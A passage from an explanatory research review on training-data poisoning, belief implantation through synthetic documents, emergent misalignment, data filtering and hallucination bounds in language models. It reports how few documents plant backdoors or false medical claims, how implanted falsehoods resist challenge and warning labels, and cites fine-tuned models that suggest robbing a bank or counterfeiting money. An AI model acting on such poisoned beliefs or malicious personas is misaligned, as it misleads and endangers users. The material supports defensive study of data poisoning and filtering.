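The supplement describes three other attempts to reduce the harm: telling a poisoned model to keep to the best medical evidence, giving it relevant research abstracts along with the prompt, and fine-tuning a more heavily poisoned version on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because these models had not learned to follow instructions or to make good use of extra material in a prompt.

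It remains unclear whether planting a false claim, like planting a backdoor, takes only a fixed number of documents regardless of the size of the corpus. Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack on a Llama 2 model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, 20 times as many as in their own experiment, because the corpus is 20 times as large. If the rule that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors also held for medical claims, 2,000 might be enough. But no other training text counteracted their backdoor trigger, whereas a corpus contains a lot of accurate writing about vaccines, and more as it grows.

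*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested the effect of adding comments that favoured one of two rivals to simulated public discussions in the training data. A small model trained without these comments preferred that rival 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when the comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, and to 73.9% when they made up 0.1%, so a hundred times as much planted text had about six times the effect. At a given percentage, the effect was roughly stable across model sizes. But the researchers varied the percentage of planted text, so their results don't show what a fixed number of comments would do in a growing corpus. Training the models to follow instructions then removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the largest, with 1.3 billion weights, kept less than 15%.

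### How deeply a falsehood takes hold

A model might repeat a false claim when asked about it but abandon it at the first objection. *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues, proposes a measure called belief depth to distinguish this from something more like conviction. It assesses whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly, whether the model maintains the claim when challenged, and whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. "Belief" here is shorthand for these patterns.

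The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights on 40,000 computer-written documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 claims. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tested whether the model would apply the claim by giving it tasks such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

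The claims were of four kinds, ranging from events the model could not have known about to violations of basic science. The table's last column comes from a separate test on a smaller Llama model, in which the researchers trained probes specifically to tell the implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could a probe tell it from a true statement? |
|---|---|---|
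| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Conceivable event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Generally yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Generally yes |

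The model stuck to most of the claims when challenged, except the egregious ones. In the debates, it often tried to persuade its opponent by citing supporting details from the false documents. More time to reason made little difference. A Qwen model fine-tuned on the cake claim noted in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Models were less consistent about egregious falsehoods. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Its original training presumably included so much text about orbits and falling objects that it could still draw on the correct law. In general, models adopted a claim more easily if the original model had already given it a fairly high probability. Across the 24 claims, this initial probability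 accounted for about 60% of the variation on most measures.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic text meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the untrue parts. Both notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The model did understand the warnings, since it easily recognised the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy. Replacing the famous people and institutions named in the documents with invented ones, or removing them, made no clear difference.

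This seems to conflict with the idea that models learn to discount unreliable sources. The difference may be that the sources in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiments had a track record, while the model couldn't learn from the fine-tuning documents what a warning implied about the text below it. If so, a developer can't count on a warning label to make a false document harmless.

Telling the model to pretend that the claim was true did work. When the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents and included this instruction in each one, the model did not keep the belief once they removed the instruction. They suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role, separately from what it normally says.

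The plausible claims generally took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. That figure isn't comparable with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, because Slocum and colleagues further trained a finished chatbot, and in their main experiments half of the new training text promoted a single falsehood. Their results show how firmly training can implant a falsehood in a model, but not how many documents it would take if they were scattered through trillions of tokens.

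Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used similar tests to compare falsehoods from training with falsehoods in a prompt. They trained one model on thousands of false claims so that it would accept any claim in a special part of its prompt. It often reasoned from a new claim almost as readily as a model trained on that claim alone, but it abandoned the claim more easily when a user pushed back. The models trained on a single falsehood, however, became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River", even though the falsehood they had learned was unrelated.

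### When bad examples spread to other subjects

Training a model on flawed examples from one field can also change how it behaves in unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment; "misaligned" means roughly that a model acts against what its developers intended. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers in that study as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

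The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The code had the same holes in both cases, but without that explanation it suggested an author who would harm an unsuspecting user.

Fine-tuning on wrong advice can misalign a model, as insecure code does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced a misaligned model, and none of the correct sets did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

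In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas. The ordinary GPT-4o suggests freelance work first, while the version fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance starts by suggesting robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Other researchers have since found the same effect in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the effects of harmful fine-tuning spread in every model and field tested, while good fine-tuning rarely caused misaligned answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

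Wang and colleagues explain the spread with personas, much as Joshi and colleagues explained truthfulness. A model's pretraining text contains many kinds of character, some of them villains. Fine-tuning that rewards bad advice can strengthen a villainous persona, since that is one way to produce such advice, and the persona then makes the model behave badly on other subjects too. To test this, they used a tool that breaks a model's activations into features. One feature, which responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, became more active in the misaligned models. Raising its activation in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and lowering it in the misaligned models made such answers less common.

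*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an even clearer result for one Qwen model. Before any bad fine-tuning, a small set of directions in the model's activations already represented personas. Blocking these directions throughout the fine-tuning kept the rate of misaligned answers at zero, compared with 27.7% without the block.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for the spread an open question, partly because researchers have tested rival explanations on different models with different training methods. It also warns that the rates can change substantially when a different automated judge scores the same answers, and that a single rate does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

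Emergent misalignment takes much more bad data than a backdoor. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in sets of 6,000 examples. Wrong health advice had an effect when it made up 25% of the set, or 1,500 examples, while insecure code had only a mild effect at 75%. The persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the models still passed every test for misalignment, so developers might be able to use it as an early warning. A language model had written all the wrong answers in these sets. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

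A small amount of good data largely reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was practically zero. A similar amount of correct health advice, which contained no code, lowered the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their original levels. The model fine-tuned on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on secure code.

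## Can the data be cleaned before training?

Developers discard most of the text they collect before training a model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes this filtering step by step for a model whose weights the company has released.

### From raw pages to a corpus

Reflection began with 245 billion web pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers. Removing exact copies left 97 billion. Software then sorted the pages into mathematics, computer code, science and engineering, other English text, and text in other languages, so that each group could have its own filters. Standard filters suit ordinary prose, and would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical text that Reflection used.

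The next step removed near-duplicates. When two documents shared most of their wording, the software kept the one from the preferred source or with the better quality score. Simple rules then filtered the text by features such as document length and word length. Reflection had a language model grade thousands of sample pages on each subject from 0 to 4, and looked for rules that raised the average grade without discarding much text. Finally, quality classifiers, which are small programs trained on a larger model's assessments, removed more low-quality pages. The table leaves out pages in other languages, which Reflection processed separately.

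| Trillions of tokens left after | Ordinary English | Science and engineering | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by subject | 100.8 | 6.9 | 111.0 |
| Removing near-duplicates | 47.0 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Simple rules | 14.9 | 3.4 | 19.5 |
| Quality classifiers | 6.7 | 2.3 | 9.7 |

Reflection also sorted the remaining English pages into twenty tiers of quality, kept the top nine, and repeated the best of them about twice during training.

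Many developers also use lists to select sources. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages whose web addresses contained banned words, which removed about 1% of the pool. Other lists name sources to include. Google trained its early model BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the public corpus OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.

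### What the filters look for

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 reports on language models and sorts their methods for filtering harmful text into eight categories, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked websites and human review. None of the eight checks whether a statement is true. Choosing authoritative sources comes closest, but it relies on a source's general reputation. The reports on several well-known models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, do not mention filtering harmful text.

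The Beam report is more recent and more open, but its pretraining filters don't target falsehood either. For safety, Reflection removed duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal data, and it plans filters for other specific harms. Its quality score measures agreement with a language model that followed a handwritten prompt. Developers evidently mean different things by "quality", since two widely used public classifiers scored only 0.65 and 0.52 against Reflection's own labels on a small set of difficult pages (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

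Reflection did check for errors in a later stage of training, which used 850 billion tokens compared with 23.8 trillion in pretraining. About three quarters of this material concerned programming, science and mathematics. The developers ran programs against tests, compared answers with published ones, and had language models judge the technical accuracy of tutorials. They repaired or discarded examples that failed. They were therefore filtering for falsehood mainly in fields where they had an answer to compare with.

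General filters can still affect false claims indirectly. If a thousand websites copy a rumour word for word, removing duplicates leaves one copy, although reworded versions survive. Quality scores can have the opposite effect, because a well-written article containing a false claim may score highly enough that the model trains on it twice.

### The arithmetic of rare documents

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents, 0.1% of them are bad, and a filter catches 95% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The filter would flag 950,000 bad documents and about 20 million good ones.

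| | Bad documents | Good documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Removed | 950,000 | 19,980,000 |
| Left | 50,000 | 979,020,000 |

Only about 4.5% of the removed documents are bad, because there are so many more good documents than bad ones that removing just 2% of the good ones still removes a large number. Losing that 2% may not matter much, unless most of the lost text concerns one subject or one group of people.

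The 50,000 bad documents that remain could matter more. Their share of the corpus has fallen from 0.1% to about 0.005%, which should greatly reduce any harm that depends on that share. But 50,000 is 200 times the 250 documents that were enough to install a simple backdoor.

A developer can recover much of the good text by running a second filter on only the flagged documents. If the second filter has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the two together remove 902,500 bad documents and only 399,600 good ones, but they leave 97,500 bad documents instead of the 50,000 left by the first filter alone. Making the first filter stricter removes more bad documents but also more good ones.

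### Removing a whole subject

The best evidence that filtering works comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and measured the unwanted knowledge with questions about related but harmless laboratory techniques. Their full filter has two stages:

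1. A program searches each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the corpus.
2. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents reads the rest, and separates the unwanted material from ordinary biology.

Because the classifier reads so few documents, running it took only 0.83% of the computing used to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the first stage flagged, which was 8.4% of the main corpus.

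When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on the unwanted subject. Their scores on unrelated benchmarks did not measurably fall. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Earlier suppression methods had generally failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on a dangerous subject, quickly stopped working even when the model was fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia articles.

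O'Brien and colleagues point out that a determined attacker could afford 10,000 training steps. They think good training text might be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that an outsider could answer easily with the summary of a particular paper, and the filtered models did well when given that summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the knowledge. Filtering out a false claim would have the same weakness, since a model could still find the claim with a search tool.

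The experiment shows that developers can keep out a subject. It does not show that they can keep out errors, because almost everything these filters removed was presumably accurate. The researchers also tried to make the filtered models even more ignorant by training them on the biology papers after a language model had rewritten them with false information. This did not substantially suppress the knowledge, and in many cases the models' scores went up. The researchers suspect that the rewritten papers taught the models enough about the field to guess better, and that errors invented separately for each document did not form a coherent false belief. The second explanation would fit Krestnikov's finding that scattered errors have less effect than coherent ones.

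### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language, such as insults and hate speech. Two groups found that models trained on data with toxic language removed were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one group's models and also found no consistent benefit from filtering.

They conjecture that the difference lies in what the filter is meant to prevent. Precise knowledge, such as the steps of a laboratory method, comes from a small number of documents, and a model can't work it out without them. A tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, doesn't require precise information, so a model can acquire it from many kinds of text. A model may also need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

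Later experiments give this some support. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether text about AI influences how models behave. Removing the 9.3% of pretraining data that its word filter flagged made models somewhat less misaligned. Adding examples of AI systems behaving well had a much larger effect.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tried to predict which training conversations would make a chatbot worse, and removed them before fine-tuning. On multiple-choice tests, this usually limited the damage better than other filters. The benefit was less clear in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, where the misalignment score rose by 0.09 with the new filter, 0.13 with no filter, and 0.21 when the researchers removed half the data at random.

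Bad behaviour can also spread through text that looks harmless. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student model wrote answers, and a misaligned teacher model guided its training on them. The researchers discarded every answer that an automated judge found incoherent or misaligned and kept the remaining 80% to 85%. After training, a Llama model gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter. Two other models also showed almost no difference.

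If the conjecture is right, filters should work better against bixonimania, an invented disease that came from a handful of documents, than against prejudice. The link between foreigners and crime, for example, comes from thousands of ordinary news reports.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Unwanted material often makes up only a few lines of a useful document. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages, although its training data was supposed to be in English. Removing every such page would also have discarded a lot of good English text.

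In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They used medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without harming the models' knowledge of biology. In both versions of the method, training did not reward the model for predicting medical tokens. The first version still let the model read those tokens, while the second replaced them with a blank marker.

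They compared each filtered model with unfiltered models trained using less computing power. The 1.8-billion-weight model trained with blank markers predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For the model trained with whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better in larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, while their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

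Token filtering might also help with an error such as "vegetative electron microscopy". A developer could leave the phrase in the training data but not train the model to produce it, and the model would still learn from surrounding text explaining that no such technique exists. This would work only for errors that somebody had already found and marked.

Labels are often wrong, however, and larger models can learn from fewer examples of the text that slips through. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still be effective if they made it flag more tokens and used more computing to make up for the lost text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, took a different approach. They kept the unwanted text in the corpus but confined what the model learned from it to one part of the network, which they later deleted:

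1. Before training, they reserve a small share of the model's weights for the unwanted subject.
2. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
3. For text that is clearly about something else, they switch the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to work without them.
4. Text with an uncertain label can change any of the weights.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

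The method tolerates errors because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still mostly changes the reserved weights, which already specialise in it. The researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model that had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Ordinary filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories got through, while the new method became less effective more slowly.

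They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. This removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but training needed 6% more computing. The model needed about 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, as did a model trained on data from which they had filtered biology and neighbouring subjects. Reserving weights for falsehoods would probably be much harder, because false statements about history, medicine and sport have little in common except being false.

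### When bad text is useful

A cleaner corpus can make later training less effective, at least for toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text in steps from zero to 25%.

The more 4chan text a model had seen in training, the more toxic its own writing was. But it also became better at recognising toxic text, and probes could identify toxicity more accurately from its activations. The researchers then made the models less toxic by shifting some of these activations as the models wrote. This worked better on models that had seen some 4chan text than on those that had seen only clean text. The benefit was greatest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and shrank above that.

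Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on too few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing the toxicity also disturbs those ideas. They found such an overlap for a rare feature in a tiny artificial model, and it shrank when they added more examples of that feature.

Developers still have reason to filter despite this result. The untreated models were worse, and anyone who has a model's weights can leave out the treatment. The result may also not hold for precise knowledge. After removing medical text, Rathi and Radford could still train their models to refuse medical questions, and this training generalised better than it did in models trained on unfiltered data.

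Some false text could likewise help a model learn what unreliable sources look like. The theory by Ravfogel and colleagues depends on this, because training only on truthful text would not teach a model to distinguish it from untruthful text. But toxic language is usually obvious from the wording, while somebody who plants a falsehood will try to make it look reliable.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto make a more general case against filtering in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). They compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Most of the filtered versions produced better small models, but models with at least 330 million weights did better when trained on the unfiltered text for long enough. These larger models could even benefit from extra documents with the words in random order. The researchers estimate that, for 240 trillion tokens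 of Common Crawl, training without a standard filter would start to give better results at about 10^30 computing operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so developers still have good reason to filter.

These experiments measured how well models predict ordinary web pages and educational text, not whether the models' answers are true. Mohri and colleagues expect false text that looks just like good text to do harm, but they argue that it is rare. To check this, they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions. For questions on medical genetics, a language model judged that an average of 2.80 documents supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. This is reassuring about textbook facts but is weak evidence about popular misconceptions, since few exam questions deal with them. An average can also hide individual questions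 on which most documents are wrong.

### Whose text the filters remove

Filters can also make a corpus less representative. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of people each one removed. They identified the people through Wikipedia and grouped them by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" origin group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

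| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for an earlier Olmo corpus | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The differences by origin were smaller and less consistent. One list of hate terms included "married to" and "of white", so it could flag a harmless sentence about a wedding. The quality filters removed much more text and affected mentions of men more, but they were poor at finding harmful language. The Wikipedia-based filter kept over 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged.

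One could reply that these effects are small compared with the imbalance already on the web. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and about 21.2% after filtering with the list of obscene words. One could also argue that losing some of the removed text does little harm. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but they want developers to check whom a filter affects and to involve people in the decisions. The developers of the earlier Olmo corpus did test their toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

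The study probably misses part of the problem. It counts only people with Wikipedia pages, so it can't detect the loss of text by or about everyone else. It also begins after English-language filtering, the step that removes the most text from linguistic minorities. When Mohri and colleagues applied a standard filter of this kind to Common Crawl, only 28.2% of the tokens remained.

### Why falsehood is harder to filter than a topic

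Documents on a given topic are easier to find than false ones. A paper on viruses contains terms that a recipe does not, so a word list can find it with little compute and a classifier can confirm the result. But a false paper on viruses uses the same terms as a true one. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differs from the correct sentence by one word, and nothing in the sentence shows which version is right. The false sentence may also appear in a novel, a quiz or an article correcting the mistake, where removing it would be pointless or harmful.

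Labelling texts as true or false is also expensive. Someone who knows a little biology can recognise a biology paper, but judging whether its claims are true may take a specialist and a search of the literature. For *MedFact* (2025), a test of how well language models find errors in Chinese medical texts, medical experts had to review samples in three rounds just to select suitable material. The makers then kept only the texts that at least one of seven leading models had misjudged.

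A document can also contain dozens of claims, only one of which is false. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) removed incorrect claims from documents and rejoined the rest. It found that using a model's own internal judgement to choose which claims to remove could make the trained model more factual. But this was fine-tuning on a limited set of documents, and checking every claim in billions of pages would take far more computation than searching for keywords.

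A language model used to check facts was itself trained on a corpus, probably one much like the corpus it is checking. Like a truth probe, it may therefore pick out what is commonly believed instead of what is true. If so, the cleaned corpus would be accurate only where common belief is accurate.

Filtering becomes much easier once somebody has exposed a falsehood. A developer can then search for bixonimania by name, as O'Brien and colleagues searched for their biological terms, and decide which documents to keep. This doesn't help models that have already trained on the claim, and it can't find falsehoods that nobody has noticed.

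## Would perfectly accurate data make a model truthful?

A base model trained on a corpus with no false statements would still produce falsehoods, because no corpus contains every fact and pretraining does not teach a model to stop when it lacks one. Kalai and Vempala worked out how often this must happen for one kind of fact in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

### Facts that follow no pattern

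A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523, even if no page in its corpus compares the two. But it can't work out a stranger's birthday, or what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary claims of this sort factoids, and their result covers only these. They assume that:

- every statement in the corpus is true, and each document contains at most one factoid;
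- the documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change;
- false factoids far outnumber true ones;
- the corpus gives no clue about which unseen factoids are true, or which are likely to turn up in future text;
- the model writes without a prompt.

The result also depends on calibration, which here concerns how often a model makes a claim, whatever confidence it expresses. A model is calibrated if, at every level of probability, the factoids it produces with that probability each account, on average, for a matching share of real text. For example, factoids produced with a probability of one in a million should each account, on average, for one millionth of real text. Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration because it rewards them for matching the corpus.

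With n documents in the corpus, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n

The share seen once is the number of factoids that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. The last two terms are tiny when the corpus is large and the subject has many more possible falsehoods than truths.

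If we remove a random document from the corpus, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else is exactly the share of documents whose fact appears only once. The next document from the same source therefore has about the same chance of stating a fact that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and since nearly all are false, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

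A model that only repeated sentences from an error-free corpus would make no mistakes. But it would give no probability to any new fact, so it would predict future text badly.

### From judging statements to writing them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound. They show that a calibrated model can't write true statements reliably unless its probabilities also separate true statements from false ones. The argument turns the model into a judge:

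1. Build a test in which half the statements are true ones from the source of the corpus, and half are false ones chosen at random.
2. Accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements.
3. Count how often this verdict is wrong.

If V is the number of valid statements, then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

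Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of real text.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but if the judge accepts a false statement, the model produces it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much. The judge can also reject true statements. A calibrated model must give the rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. The true ones can account for at most V/E of this, because the model gives each one a probability of 1/E or less, so the rest must go to false ones.

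Anything that makes statements hard to judge, not just missing knowledge, therefore causes errors in writing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models receive words as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one. Fact-checking the training data would not have fixed DeepSeek-V3's mistake.

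### The birthday example

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, apply the argument to questions and allow "I don't know" as a valid answer. They assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training text always gives either that answer, in a fixed wording, or "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%:

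error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions answered exactly once divided by N, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20%, N is 10 billion and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0017, or about 19.3%. With only 1 million examples it falls to 7.7%, because the correction for chance is larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that would err about 20% of the time, so nobody could prove a much higher bound.

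The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 200 people mentioned once each and 100 celebrities sharing the other 800 mentions. The people mentioned once account for 20% of the mentions but two thirds of the people. The model may have memorised their birthdays, so its errors need not be about them. Their share of the mentions indicates how often a future question will be about somebody whose birthday the corpus never gave.

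Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus does not remove the problem, since the theorem already allows for them. A model trained to predict such text learns when writers admit ignorance, which is a poor guide to which facts the model lacks. For example, obituary writers usually know the date of birth, so their text can teach a model to give a date even when it has not learned the correct one.

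The bound gives little reason to expect errors about facts that a corpus repeats. As that suggests, models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. But they are notorious for inventing books and articles, even though most real titles appear in several places, such as publication lists and the author's web page. Kalai and Vempala conclude that these errors aren't statistically necessary, and suggest that the models' limited capacity may be the cause.

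*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in experiments. The general pattern was informative, but the size of each effect varied considerably with the model's type and capacity and with the data. The 20% figure therefore applies to an idealised base model and would be a poor forecast for any particular chatbot.

### Ways around the bound

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their lower bound on the hallucination rate subtracts miscalibration, so it doesn't imply that a model must hallucinate if it has moved far enough from the statistics of its corpus. A model does this when it declines to give a birthday where real text would give one. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." Commercial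 models also move away from calibration in post-training. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterward.

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination if the model keeps making new claims. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) defines its title term as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under assumptions similar to Kalai and Vempala's, it proves that a model with any innovation very probably hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone can't prevent this. The proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can get a new sum right because it has learned the rule.

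Another argument for inevitability comes from computability theory, the study of what computers can calculate. For any model, its proofs construct a set of right answers that differs from the model's answers somewhere. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) shows that a suitable algorithm with enough good data can make these unavoidable errors as improbable as one likes. The proof does not establish whether anyone could collect that much data. For birthdays, that would require a corpus that covers almost everybody users ask about.

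Given these bounds, developers can reduce errors about arbitrary facts in two main ways. They can teach a model to decline to answer, and they can give it a source where it can look facts up.

### When a guess pays

Chatbots still guess when they could simply abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers measure progress. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero. Even a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average.

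If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table applies this scoring rule to a guess that is 60% likely to be right and to the two models from the pharmacist example. One model gave 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The other gave 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and declined to answer 30 questions.

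| Points lost for a wrong answer | A guess pays if its chance of being right is above | Expected score of a 60% guess | Model that always answers | Model that declines 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 80 | 65 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 20 | 50 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −100 | 20 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline.

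The 2026 paper reports a test of this using a simple method of reducing errors. A model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The test used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's published scores.

| | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
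|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

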